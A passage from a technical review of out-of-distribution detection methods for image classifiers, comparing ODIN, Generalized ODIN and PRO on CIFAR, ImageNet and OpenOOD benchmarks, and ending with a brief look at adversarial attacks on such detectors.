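Hsu and colleagues tested ODIN with this rule on two types of network. Averaging their AUROC figures over six collections of real images, and leaving out noise, gives:

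| Network and training data | Softmax baseline | ODIN, ε chosen from ID images |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.9% | 90.3% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 76.6% | 83.9% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 90.7% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 79.8% |

They describe this version of ODIN as significantly better than the baseline, but for real images that is true only of the CIFAR-100 networks. With the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC fell on all six collections, including a drop from 87.7% to 63.9% on house numbers. FPR95 improved on three collections and got worse on the other three.

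An ε too large for CIFAR-10 networks would explain this pattern. But Hsu and colleagues give no figures for these networks with temperature scaling alone, so the temperature could also be responsible.

Results from Jevnisek and Avidan suggest that the choice of ε matters. They used the same temperature but took their perturbation sizes from earlier work (0.001 for CIFAR-10 and 0.006 for CIFAR-100). They report that ODIN lowered the average FPR95 over ten OOD collections from 56.8% to 35.3% on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and raised AUROC from 89.0% to 90.1%. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 77.5% to 57.2%. One fixed ε can therefore work for many kinds of OOD image. But the two values differ by a factor of six, so a developer with a new training dataset can't simply copy one of them.

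### Writing each logit as a quotient

Generalized ODIN, the full method that Hsu and colleagues propose, also changes the network. They start from the fact that a classifier's probabilities take for granted that the image is ID. By the definition of conditional probability,

p(class, given that x is ID) = p(class and ID) / p(ID)

where both probabilities on the right are for the image x. Suppose an unfamiliar image has a 10% probability of being ID, and a 9% probability of being both ID and a cat. The classifier then reports 0.09/0.10, or 90%, for "cat". Both numbers on the right are low, which is the information a detector needs, but the division hides it.

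To recover that information, Hsu and colleagues build the division into the network. Each logit becomes

logit i = hᵢ(x) / g(x)

The network computes one h for each class and divides each h by a single g between 0 and 1. This doesn't change the predicted class, because g is positive and the same for every class. Training uses the ordinary classification loss and only ID images. The detector's score is the largest h, without the division by g, and the perturbation moves the image in the direction that raises this h.

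The loss doesn't force h and g to behave like the two probabilities, but Hsu and colleagues argue that training encourages it. For an unusual training image, it can be hard to make h large, but the network can still produce a large logit by making g small. Suppose a typical image has an h of 0.9 and a g of 0.10, while an unusual one has 0.5 and 0.05. Their top logits, h/g, are 9 and 10, so h ranks the typical image higher even though its logit is lower.

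They tried three forms of h: the weighted sum of features that ordinary classifiers use, the negative of the squared distance from the features to a learned centre for the class, and the cosine of the angle between the features and a learned direction for the class.

### Separating the quotient from the perturbation

Hsu and colleagues report AUROC for the new networks with and without the perturbation. These are averages over eight OOD collections, including two of noise, for a ResNet-34:

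| Form of h | CIFAR-10, quotient only | CIFAR-10, with perturbation | CIFAR-100, quotient only | CIFAR-100, with perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 97.0% | 98.6% | 72.3% | 83.3% |
| Squared distance | 98.1% | 98.6% | 95.1% | 96.5% |
| Cosine | 97.9% | 97.8% | 94.2% | 96.2% |

The softmax baseline on an ordinary ResNet-34 averages 89.3% for CIFAR-10 and 72.5% for CIFAR-100. With the cosine form, which Hsu and colleagues recommend as the most robust, the quotient raises the CIFAR-100 average by 21.7 points and the perturbation adds another 2.0. The quotient adds 8.6 points on CIFAR-10, where the perturbation adds nothing. The perturbation helps most where the quotient fails, as with the weighted sum on CIFAR-100, but the result is still far below what the other two forms achieve without perturbation.

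On house numbers, the perturbation lowered AUROC by 0.4 to 1.5 points in five of the six combinations of training data and form of h. These drops are small compared with the variation between training runs, but they fit the concern that one ε can't suit every kind of OOD image. The effect on FPR95 might be larger, but Hsu and colleagues don't report FPR95 for the quotient alone.

The quotient's success doesn't confirm the probabilistic explanation. If g estimated the probability that an image is ID, it should work as a detector by itself. But with the cosine form on CIFAR-100, g's AUROC averages 46% over the six collections of real images, slightly worse than guessing. Hsu and colleagues suspect overfitting, and stronger regularisation during training raised the average to 80%.

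In the cosine form, dividing by g also widens the range of the logits. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so without a divisor the softmax could never give a class a probability above 45% with ten classes, or 7% with 100, and the network could not fit its training labels confidently. Fixing g at 1 lowers the average AUROC to 75% on CIFAR-10 and 57% on CIFAR-100.

Techapanurak and colleagues independently developed a very similar network, which multiplies cosines by a learned scale instead of dividing them by g. In their tests on shrunken Tiny ImageNet, a constant scale could work as well as a learned one. With CIFAR-10 as training data, a constant of 32 gave an AUROC of 96.5%, against 95.2% for the learned scale, but a constant of 128 gave only 62.0%. With CIFAR-100, the best constant was 64. Learning the scale therefore seems useful mainly because it avoids another setting to tune. After one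 more change to training, their detector reached 97.7% on CIFAR-10 and 95.8% on CIFAR-100 without perturbation, so there was no ε to choose.

Both methods require training a new network, so neither is a post-hoc detector, and both somewhat reduce classification accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Hsu and colleagues' ResNet-34 classified 78.5% of test images correctly in its ordinary form and 75.8% with the cosine quotient.

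### New classes and new styles

Hsu and colleagues also tested larger images from DomainNet, a collection of 345 classes in several styles. They trained a ResNet-34 on photographs of 173 classes, then measured AUROC separately for new classes, new styles and both together:

| OOD images | Softmax baseline | ODIN, ε chosen from ID images | Generalized ODIN (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes, photographs | 75.1% | 69.9% | 69.8% |
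| Known classes, sketches | 75.5% | 80.7% | 84.5% |
| Known classes, quick drawings | 78.8% | 96.4% | 96.9% |
| New classes, sketches | 81.8% | 85.7% | 89.1% |
| New classes, quick drawings | 80.5% | 96.9% | 97.4% |

ODIN and Generalized ODIN improved on the baseline whenever the style changed. When only the classes changed, both did about five points worse than the baseline, although they needed several times as much computation.

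Whether the gains on known classes count as improvements depends on the detector's purpose. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark defines a sketch of a known class as ID, so flagging it counts as a mistake there. Flagging it makes sense, however, if the classifier tends to mislabel sketches. The first row is the relevant one for a system that has to notice new kinds of object in ordinary photographs.

### Using known classes as stand-ins

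Another way to tune without OOD images is to treat some of the training classes as new. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, remove randomly chosen classes from the training data, train a new network on the rest, and use the removed classes as OOD examples. They repeat this with different random choices, pick the settings that work best on average, and apply them to the original network. For CIFAR-10, this means training 50 extra networks.

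They compared this method with tuning on Gaussian noise and on adversarial images, using five newer detectors but not ODIN. Removing classes helped most with detectors that have several settings. For one with three settings, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, AUROC was 86.2% when tuned with removed classes and 71.8% when tuned with noise. With a fixed temperature, ODIN has only ε to tune, which should make it less sensitive to the choice of tuning data. But that choice can matter even for a detector with one setting. For a detector that compares an image with its nearest training images and has only the number of neighbours to tune, AUROC on one ImageNet test was 86.0% with removed classes and 63.8% with noise.

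Liang and colleagues' 80-class experiment suggests that this method would choose almost no perturbation for ODIN. The ε that worked best for detecting the removed classes was as low as 0.00005 on the larger Wide ResNet. A developer who got such a result could drop the perturbation, and the backward pass with it, with little loss in near-OOD detection. On the DenseNet, doing so would also lose the perturbation's benefit on far-OOD images.

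## Do the gains hold on later benchmarks and larger models?

The gains do not hold on near-OOD images, where ODIN is usually worse than the plain softmax score when every detector uses the same networks and tuning images. ODIN beats softmax on far-OOD images for ImageNet, but so does max logit, which uses the largest logit as its score and needs no perturbation. Results vary more in tests from 2026. ODIN performed at chance level on one collection of ordinary photographs, but led softmax by 25 points on average when the images were corrupted.

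### Shared networks and shared tuning images

In the early tests, researchers trained their own networks and often tuned ODIN on images like those in the test. The OpenOOD benchmark removes both differences between studies. Zhang and colleagues run every post-hoc detector on the same classifiers: three separately trained ResNet-18 networks for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet), and one standard ResNet-50 for the full ImageNet.

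For tuning, the benchmark sets aside some ID images and some OOD images whose classes don't appear in the test. The OOD tuning images are 1,000 Tiny ImageNet photographs from 20 classes for CIFAR, and 1,763 photographs from the varied OpenImage-O collection for ImageNet. The software tries a list of settings and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on the tuning images. For ODIN, the list has four temperatures from 1 to 1000 and two perturbation sizes, 0.0014 and 0.0028. Because the list has no perturbation size of zero, the search can't turn the perturbation off even where it does harm.

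The near-OOD images for each CIFAR dataset come from the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet. The far-OOD images are handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenes (Places365). For ImageNet, the near-OOD datasets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other classes, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-selected images. The far-OOD datasets are textures, OpenImage-O and iNaturalist (plants and animals).

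Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scene images that overlapped with CIFAR classes. They also excluded the ODIN paper's downscaled LSUN and Tiny ImageNet datasets because they contain artifacts.

### ODIN against three cheaper scores

The table shows AUROC for ODIN and three detectors that need only one forward pass. "Calibrated" is the softmax score at the mild temperature that makes the classifier's probabilities most accurate. The figures come from Zhang and colleagues, except the max logit's far-OOD result for CIFAR-100, which comes from Chen and colleagues.

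| Training data | OOD images | Softmax | Calibrated | Max logit | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 91.0% | 91.1% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 80.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 78.7% | 79.7% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 80.3% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.1% | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.7% |
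| ImageNet | Near | 76.0% | 77.1% | 76.5% | 74.8% |
| ImageNet | Far | 85.2% | 87.6% | 89.6% | 89.5% |

On near-OOD images, ODIN scores lowest of the four detectors on every benchmark. Its largest gap to softmax is 5.2 points, on CIFAR-10, where its standard deviation across training runs was 1.9 points. On far-OOD images, it beats softmax on three of the four benchmarks, by up to 4.2 points.

Chen and colleagues report the same figures for ODIN and softmax on CIFAR and the full ImageNet. They used the benchmark's networks, so the agreement is not an independent replication.

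Comparing ODIN with the max logit gives an estimate of how much of ODIN's result comes from the perturbation. At a very high temperature, the softmax score ranks images by the top logit minus the mean of all the logits. Ordinary training leaves that mean close to zero for every image. The training loss depends only on differences between logits, so it doesn't affect the sum of the last layer's weights across classes, and weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, gradually brings that sum toward zero. The max logit should therefore rank images almost exactly as temperature scaling does at T = 1000.

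On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, the three detectors without a perturbation score between 87.5% and 88.1%. Temperature makes little difference there, so the perturbation must cause nearly all of ODIN's loss. On far-OOD images for ImageNet, the max logit does as well as ODIN, so temperature scaling alone can account for ODIN's whole gain over softmax. The perturbation helps most clearly on far-OOD images for ImageNet-200, where ODIN leads the max logit by 0.6 points.

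OpenOOD's short list of perturbation sizes may understate ODIN's performance. In the ODIN paper's near-OOD test with 20 held-out classes, the best ε for the DenseNet was a seventh of the smallest value on that list. A smaller ε would probably reduce the near-OOD losses, but as ε approaches zero, ODIN becomes temperature scaling alone while still running the extra passes.

### Opposite results on two collections of digits

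Chen and colleagues report that ODIN's AUROC for CIFAR-10, averaged over all six OOD datasets, is 86.3%, against 89.8% for softmax. ODIN outperforms softmax only on MNIST, where it scores 95.2% against 92.6%. On each of the other five, it scores 3 to 7 points lower.

The average FPR95 rises from 37.2% with softmax to 63.8% with ODIN. Under the benchmark's definition, FPR95 is the share of familiar images that a detector flags as OOD when it catches 95% of OOD images.

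The results for CIFAR-100 are even more uneven. Chen and colleagues tested the benchmark's network and four others from RobustBench, a collection of networks trained to cope with corrupted or deliberately altered images. Each cell below gives the AUROC of softmax and then of ODIN, with the networks named as in the paper:

| CIFAR-100 network | MNIST | House numbers | Average of six collections |
|---|---|---|---|
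| Benchmark's ResNet-18 | 76.1% → 83.8% | 78.4% → 74.5% | 78.6% → 79.5% |
| LRR | 74.7% → 95.0% | 78.9% → 66.3% | 77.8% → 77.7% |
| Binary | 67.0% → 91.1% | 81.0% → 64.4% | 76.4% → 76.9% |
| LRR-CARD-Deck | 70.3% → 80.1% | 84.2% → 84.8% | 79.5% → 80.6% |
| AugMix-ResNeXt | 80.6% → 95.7% | 78.5% → 66.7% | 78.9% → 77.9% |

The averages barely change, but on the Binary network ODIN gains 24 points on MNIST and loses 17 on house numbers. Both collections show digits, so the difference can't come from how far their content is from the training classes. MNIST images are pale digits on plain black backgrounds, while the house numbers are colour photographs. The perturbation would have these opposite effects if MNIST images had smaller input gradients than equally confident ID images and house numbers had larger ones, but this is a guess because Chen and colleagues don't report gradient sizes by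 collection.

The choice of tuning images probably matters as well. The Mahalanobis detector paper tuned ODIN on house numbers, and ODIN's AUROC on that dataset was 7 points higher than softmax's. OpenOOD takes its tuning images from Tiny ImageNet, and there ODIN's AUROC on house numbers is 7 points lower than softmax's, at 84.6% against 91.5%. Both networks are ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, but their depths differ.

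### A table that contradicts its text

Chen and colleagues also tested ODIN on ImageNet networks whose training used mixed or distorted images. Their text states that ODIN's far-OOD results are below softmax on all of these networks, but their table shows the opposite for three of the four:

| Training procedure | Near-OOD, softmax | Near-OOD, ODIN | Far-OOD, softmax | Far-OOD, ODIN | Far-OOD, max logit |
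|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 74.8% | 85.2% | 89.5% | 89.6% |
| PixMix | 76.9% | 74.3% | 85.6% | 84.5% | 89.2% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 77.7% | 86.7% | 91.1% | 90.9% |
| RegMixup | 77.0% | 75.2% | 86.3% | 88.8% | 89.3% |

The table is more likely to be right, because its figures for the standard network match those of Zhang and colleagues. The sentence would nearly fit the near-OOD results, so it may name the wrong group.

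Across five kinds of network for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet, ODIN's average near-OOD AUROC is lower than that of softmax in 13 of the 14 cases. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the shortfall ranges from 0.2 to 13 points.

### Related detectors on the same benchmark

Generalized ODIN, which retrains the network with a different last layer, does better than softmax on small images. Zhang and colleagues report a far-OOD AUROC of 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 90.7% and 77.8% for softmax. On ImageNet, its far-OOD AUROC is 85.5%, about the same as softmax, and its near-OOD AUROC is 5 points below softmax.

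The Mahalanobis detector with combined layers does much worse in OpenOOD than in its original tests, where it consistently beat ODIN. Its AUROC is 73.9% on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10 and 49.7% on near-OOD images for ImageNet, which is no better than guessing. These results don't isolate the perturbation's effect, but they are another case where strong early results didn't hold on a later benchmark.

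### Does false confidence explain the near-OOD losses?

Chen and colleagues attribute the near-OOD losses to false confidence, because OOD scores can rise while ID scores already near 1 barely can. But this limit on ID scores can't by itself lower AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

In a network with two classes, the softmax score at T = 1 depends only on the gap between the two logits. The perturbation widens both gaps by 1 in the first pair below, but widens the OOD image's gap by more in the second.

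| | Gap before and after | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, ID image | 6 → 7 | 0.998 → 0.999 |
| Pair 1, OOD image | 2 → 3 | 0.88 → 0.95 |
| Pair 2, ID image | 2.5 → 3 | 0.92 → 0.95 |
| Pair 2, OOD image | 2 → 3.5 | 0.88 → 0.97 |

In the first pair, the OOD score rises by 0.07 and the ID score hardly moves, but the ID image still ranks higher. The upper limit of 1 narrows the gap between the scores without changing their order. In the second pair, the order reverses, although neither image started close to the limit. AUROC therefore falls because OOD images gain more than ID images of similar confidence, not because very confident ID images have stopped rising.

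Rounding is a partial exception. In 32-bit arithmetic, the softmax score rounds to exactly 1 once the gap exceeds about 17, so all such images tie. These ties could matter at T = 1, but a temperature of 1000 prevents them.

Chen and colleagues' measurements of score shifts don't settle the question either. They perturbed images in the direction that should lower the score, the opposite of ODIN's, and the shifts don't show how the images' ranking by score would change.

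One pattern in the OpenOOD results does fit their explanation. ODIN generally trails softmax by more on near-OOD detection when the classifier is more accurate. The gap is 5.2 points on CIFAR-10 (95% accuracy) and 3.1 on ImageNet-200 (86%), but only 0.4 on CIFAR-100 (about 77%) and 1.3 on ImageNet (about 76%). More accurate networks tend to be more confident on ID images, so more of their scores would be near the limit.

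But four benchmarks that differ in many other ways are weak evidence. The results on digits also suggest that the OOD images themselves matter. MNIST and the house numbers are tested against the same ID images on the same network, so the confidence of the ID images can't explain why ODIN improves on one collection and gets worse on the other.

### Clean and corrupted images

Lee and colleagues tested ODIN in 2026 as a baseline for DART, a detector that updates its estimates of typical ID and OOD features as test images arrive. They fixed ODIN's ε at 0.002 for every network. Their corrupted-image tests apply 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow and heavy compression, to both ID and OOD images at the highest standard severity.

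These are the AUROC results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. ImageNet-O is a set of 2,000 difficult images from other classes, and Places and SUN contain scenes.

| OOD images | Clean, softmax | Clean, ODIN | Corrupted, softmax | Corrupted, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 75.4% | 94.5% | 55.6% | 68.0% |
| Textures | 84.0% | 91.4% | 54.9% | 85.8% |
| Places | 85.1% | 64.4% | 63.2% | 93.0% |
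| SUN | 86.0% | 64.7% | 65.3% | 93.7% |
| iNaturalist | 91.7% | 51.1% | 69.6% | 92.2% |
| Average | 84.4% | 73.2% | 61.7% | 86.5% |

On clean images, ODIN is far better than softmax on two collections and far worse on three, but on corrupted images it is better on all five. Temperature scaling can't explain this lead, since the max logit averages only 62.0% on the corrupted images. ODIN also led when each batch mixed all 15 kinds of corruption, with an AUROC of 92.2% against 62.7% for softmax.

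However, ODIN's AUROC on iNaturalist rises from 51% to 92% when the images are corrupted, which is suspicious because corruption makes it harder to see what the images show.

Results for other detectors in the same test suggest that the damage may not have affected the two groups equally. ViM, which compares an image's features with those of the training data, has an AUROC of 8.6% on corrupted iNaturalist. This is so far below 50% that ViM must have nearly always rated the corrupted ImageNet photographs as less like the training data than the corrupted iNaturalist photographs. Lee and colleagues attribute such failures to training statistics that no longer fit damaged images, which could explain an AUROC near 50% but hardly explains one of 8.6%.

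The same severity setting can damage images of different sizes unequally. For example, noise added to a large photograph partly averages out when software shrinks it. ODIN may therefore be separating the groups partly by how damaged they look. Unequal damage can dominate a result. In another of Lee and colleagues' tests, DART's AUROC fell to 0.3% when the ImageNet images had the most severe damage and the iNaturalist images had milder damage.

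Even if the gains are real, they apply when conditions such as the weather affect photographs of known and unknown classes alike. They don't show that ODIN would accept an altered photograph of a known class while rejecting a clean one of an unknown class. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors other than ODIN, counting both clean and altered photographs of known classes as in-distribution, and near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet fell by more than 10 points for most of them.

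### Why the results disagree with OpenOOD

The two benchmarks' different OOD collections explain only part of their disagreement on clean images. Both benchmarks include iNaturalist and use a standard ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. ODIN's far-OOD AUROC in OpenOOD averages 89.5% over three collections. Even if ODIN scored 100% on the other two, its AUROC on iNaturalist would have to be at least 68.4%, well above the 51.1% in the DART test.

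The batches are also unlikely to be the cause. Lee and colleagues compute AUROC on batches of 100 ID and 100 OOD images and average the results. AUROC is a probability over pairs of images, so the average over random batches should match the AUROC on the full collections.

A fixed ε can hurt ODIN, because no single value suits every network and dataset. But 0.002 lies between the two values that OpenOOD tests, so if both studies use the same pixel scale, ε alone is unlikely to explain a drop to chance-level detection. If Lee and colleagues apply 0.002 to rescaled pixel values, the images change only about a quarter as much, so the perturbation should have less effect.

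Temperature (T) is a more likely cause. OpenOOD sets it using tuning images, whereas Lee and colleagues' description of ODIN gives a value for ε but none for T. Differences in code could also matter. The detectors library, for example, omits the perturbation by default. The clean DART results are therefore better evidence of the risk of using ODIN with fixed settings than of its performance when tuned.

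### Larger networks and transformers

Lee and colleagues ran the same tests on four other networks. RegNetY-16GF is a convolutional network that needs about four times as much computation per image as a ResNet-50. ViT-Tiny and Swin-T are small vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and repeatedly combine information across them. Each result is an average over five OOD collections.

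| Network | Training data | Clean, softmax | Clean, ODIN | Corrupted, softmax | Corrupted, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY-16GF | ImageNet | 86.9% | 81.9% | 72.8% | 80.0% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 75.3% | 69.5% | 61.6% | 64.5% |
| ViT-Tiny | CIFAR-100 | 79.8% | 71.2% | 57.0% | 60.5% |
| Swin-T | CIFAR-100 | 84.3% | 63.7% | 63.4% | 63.6% |

On clean images, ODIN does worse than softmax on every network, and on both transformers it does worse on all five collections. The max logit does better than softmax on these transformers, at 84.5% for ViT-Tiny and 89.5% for Swin-T, so if Lee and colleagues used a high temperature, the perturbation must be what makes ODIN worse. The same is true if they used T = 1, because ODIN would then differ from softmax only in the perturbation.

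On corrupted images, ODIN beats softmax by 7 points on the RegNet and by at most 3.5 on the transformers. The max logit does slightly better than ODIN on ViT-Tiny and 4 points better on Swin-T, so the perturbation isn't worthwhile on those two models even on corrupted images.

Both transformers are small, and Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on only 100 classes. Zhang and colleagues tested a few of the strongest detectors on ImageNet with a larger transformer, ViT-B, but did not include ODIN. The two detectors that did best on a ResNet-50 did much worse on transformers, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because most post-hoc detectors were designed for convolutional networks. Lee and colleagues also left ODIN out of their comparison on CLIP, which matches images with class names.

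### Medical images

There is much less evidence for images other than ordinary photographs. The OpenOOD (2022) software includes a benchmark of chest X-rays from a COVID dataset, with CT scans and bone X-rays as near-OOD images. But version 1.5 concentrates on the four photographic benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues give no results for X-rays.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier summarise two other medical benchmarks. In one, no detector beat the softmax score across all the sources of failure it tested, not all of which were unfamiliar images. In the other, detectors based on a network's internal features did best. ODIN takes its score from the logits, so the second result gives no reason to expect it to do well on medical images, though the summary doesn't mention ODIN.

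## What happens if the perturbation lowers confidence instead of raising it?

Lowering confidence can also separate ID from OOD images, and on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 networks it works better than raising it, as ODIN does. Chen and colleagues' detector, Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection (PRO), perturbs each image to lower its score, assuming that OOD scores fall further than ID scores. However, the benefit is small on ImageNet, and PRO usually needs more computation than ODIN. Neither method reliably protects against someone who alters images to fool the detector.

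### How PRO works

PRO starts from an existing score, such as the softmax score, and processes each image in this order:

1. Score the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient of the score and move every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the score.
3. Score the altered image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from the latest image until it has moved K times.
5. Use the lowest of the K + 1 scores.

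In symbols, with g as the score and x₀ as the original image:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ − ε · sign(∇g(xₜ₋₁))

PRO score = min{g(x₀), g(x₁), …, g(x_K)}

Chen and colleagues allow at most seven steps, to limit computation. They choose ε and K using the benchmark's tuning images, which include OOD examples.

PRO keeps the lowest score instead of the last one because a downward step can overshoot. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs gives "cat" a logit 0.5 above "dog", for a softmax score of 0.62. If a step reduces that gap by 3, "dog" leads by 2.5 and the score rises to 0.92. PRO would keep the 0.62, and its final score is never higher than the original. Overshooting may be why many OOD scores rose when Chen and colleagues took a large downward step.

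### The cost of several steps

Each step adds a backward pass and a forward pass to the original forward pass. In units of one forward pass, the total is 2K + 1 if the code skips the weight gradients and 3K + 1 if it computes them:

| Steps (K) | Weight gradients skipped | Weight gradients computed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as ODIN) | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 5 | 11 | 16 |
| 7 | 15 | 22 |

The algorithm as published takes more computation because it computes a gradient after every scoring, including the last, where the gradient is not used. This adds the equivalent of one forward pass, or two if weight gradients are also computed. With K = 1 and no weight gradients, the total rises from the equivalent of 3 forward passes to 4.

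Chen and colleagues list three steps as an example setting for PRO with the ordinary softmax score on CIFAR-10. Running three steps takes more than twice as much computation as ODIN. The steps must run one after another, so latency rises with the number of steps, K. Peak memory should be about the same as for ODIN, because the software can discard each step's intermediate results before the next.

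### Why robust training might help

Chen and colleagues expect PRO to work best on networks that have had adversarial training, which means training on images altered to raise the loss. They show that if the worst-case loss within the allowed perturbation averages less than L over ID images, then

average of the lowest softmax scores > exp(−L)

This follows because the loss is minus the log probability of the correct class, so the lowest log probability for each image averages more than −L. By Jensen's inequality, the average probability is at least the exponential of the average log probability, so it is more than e^−L. If L is 0.2, for example, the lowest ID scores average at least about 0.82. The proof assumes that the network predicts the correct class, but this assumption is unnecessary because the score is the largest probability, which is never below the correct class's.

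The bound doesn't cover OOD images. Chen and colleagues reason that the network isn't trained to be robust on them, so their scores should fall further. That is plausible, but robustness might carry over to near-OOD images that share many features with the training data. The bound also covers only the average ID score, while the ID images a detector misclassifies are those with the lowest scores.

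Their experiments don't really test this argument, because most of their robust networks came from RobustBench's top models for common corruptions. A network that copes with common corruptions can still have a high loss under the worst possible perturbation.

### Results on small and large images

The table compares the softmax score with and without PRO on five networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over OpenOOD's six OOD collections. FPR95 here is the share of ID images flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD images.

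| Network | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, PRO | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's ResNet-18 | 37.2% | 31.4% | 89.8% | 90.1% |
| LRR | 32.9% | 26.4% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| LRR-CARD-Deck | 21.4% | 23.1% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Binary-CARD-Deck | 25.2% | 29.1% | 92.2% | 91.8% |
| AugMix-ResNeXt | 25.2% | 25.1% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

PRO lowers FPR95 by about six points on both the benchmark's network and LRR, the robust network that Chen and colleagues feature. It makes little difference or does harm on the other three robust networks, so robustness alone doesn't predict whether PRO will help.

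AUROC barely changes on any of the networks. Under this definition, FPR95 depends on the OOD images with the highest scores, so lowering some of those scores can reduce FPR95 a lot without changing AUROC much.

Most of the gain on the benchmark's network comes from OOD images that resemble the training data. FPR95 falls from 53.1% to 38.2% when CIFAR-100 is the OOD dataset, but rises from 23.6% to 28.7% on MNIST.

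PRO can do better with other scores. GEN, a generalised entropy score, uses many of the class probabilities instead of only the largest. Applying PRO to GEN on the LRR network cuts FPR95 from 42.9% to 19.8% and raises AUROC from 92.1% to 95.0%.

On a standard ImageNet network, PRO raises the softmax score's AUROC by only 0.9 points for near-OOD images and 0.3 for far-OOD images, and it makes far-OOD FPR95 slightly worse. The example setting for PRO with temperature scaling on ImageNet is a single step of 0.00001, which is almost no perturbation.

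Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to in-distribution (ID) images. They applied the same perturbation to networks with different numbers of classes and found that ID scores shifted more when there were more classes. If ID scores also fall, the perturbation separates ID images from out-of-distribution images less.

Image size and network accuracy may also contribute, along with the number of classes. ImageNet photographs have about 49 times as many pixel values as CIFAR images, so the same ε can add up to a larger change in the score. The ImageNet network is also less accurate, so fewer of its in-distribution scores are likely to be close to 1, where the perturbation hardly changes them.

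### Do ODIN and PRO contradict each other?

ODIN needs ID scores to rise more than OOD scores, and PRO needs OOD scores to fall more than ID scores. Both could be true of the same images if the steps were large, because a score can respond differently in each direction. For a small step, though, the rise and the fall are about the same size:

log S(x̃) ≈ log S(x) ± ε · Σⱼ |gⱼ|

The plus sign applies to ODIN and the minus sign to one step of PRO. Suppose an ID image and images from two OOD collections all have a softmax score of 0.6, and ε is 0.001:

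| Image | Sum of absolute gradients | Score after an upward step | Score after a downward step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 200 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| OOD collection A | 100 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| OOD collection B | 300 | 0.81 | 0.44 |

The upward step correctly puts the ID image above the image from collection A, and the downward step puts it below. For collection B, only the downward step gives the correct order. At the same temperature and starting score, a difference in gradients that helps one step therefore hurts the other.

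Chen and colleagues' results on digits closely follow this pattern. These are average AUROC figures over five networks for each training dataset, with PRO applied to the softmax score:

| Training data | OOD images | Softmax | ODIN | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 94.4% | 97.0% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 91.9% | 82.1% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST | 73.7% | 89.1% | 70.1% |
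| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 80.2% | 71.3% | 83.2% |

PRO does worse than softmax on MNIST and better on house numbers for all ten networks. ODIN does the reverse in 19 of the 20 comparisons. The most likely explanation is that house numbers have larger input gradients than equally confident in-distribution images, while MNIST images have smaller ones. This explanation is inferred from the detection results, not from measured gradients.

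ODIN also changes the temperature, which could explain part of its gain on MNIST but not its loss on house numbers for the benchmark's CIFAR-10 network. The energy score (the logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials) uses no perturbation and does slightly better than softmax on house numbers, at 91.8%.

The measurements behind the two premises are inconclusive. Liang and colleagues compared images with equal scores, but Chen and colleagues compared all images, including confident ID images whose scores barely move at T = 1. The score shifts that Chen and colleagues measured can therefore satisfy PRO's premise without improving the ranking of ID images above OOD images.

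PRO's results at a high temperature are more informative because the ranking then depends on the average gap, which has no upper limit. Chen and colleagues list T = 1000 as an example setting for PRO with temperature scaling on CIFAR-10. On the benchmark's network, this version averages an AUROC of 91.5%, compared with 90.0% for the energy score and 86.3% for ODIN, and it beats the energy score on every dataset except MNIST. If those runs used T = 1000, the gap must generally have fallen further for OOD images than for ID images that started with similar gaps.

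This conflicts with ODIN's premise for that network and those OOD images, but it doesn't refute Liang and colleagues' measurements on a DenseNet with different OOD datasets. Tuning also favoured PRO somewhat, because its perturbation could be set close to zero, whereas the smallest ε available to ODIN in the benchmark was 0.0014.

### How an attacker can fool a detector

Someone with access to a network's weights can use its gradients to alter images so that the detector misjudges them. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) distinguishes attacks that make a detector accept OOD images from attacks that make it flag ID images. In a self-driving car, an attack that hides an unfamiliar hazard such as fog could keep the car from slowing down. An attack on an ID image could make the detector reject a real stop sign.

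In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked both ID and OOD images on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. They changed each pixel value by at most 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image can store. The figures are averages over six OOD collections, and FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted.

| Detector | FPR95, unaltered | FPR95, attacked | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked |
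|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 51.7% | 100.0% | 91.6% | 10.3% |
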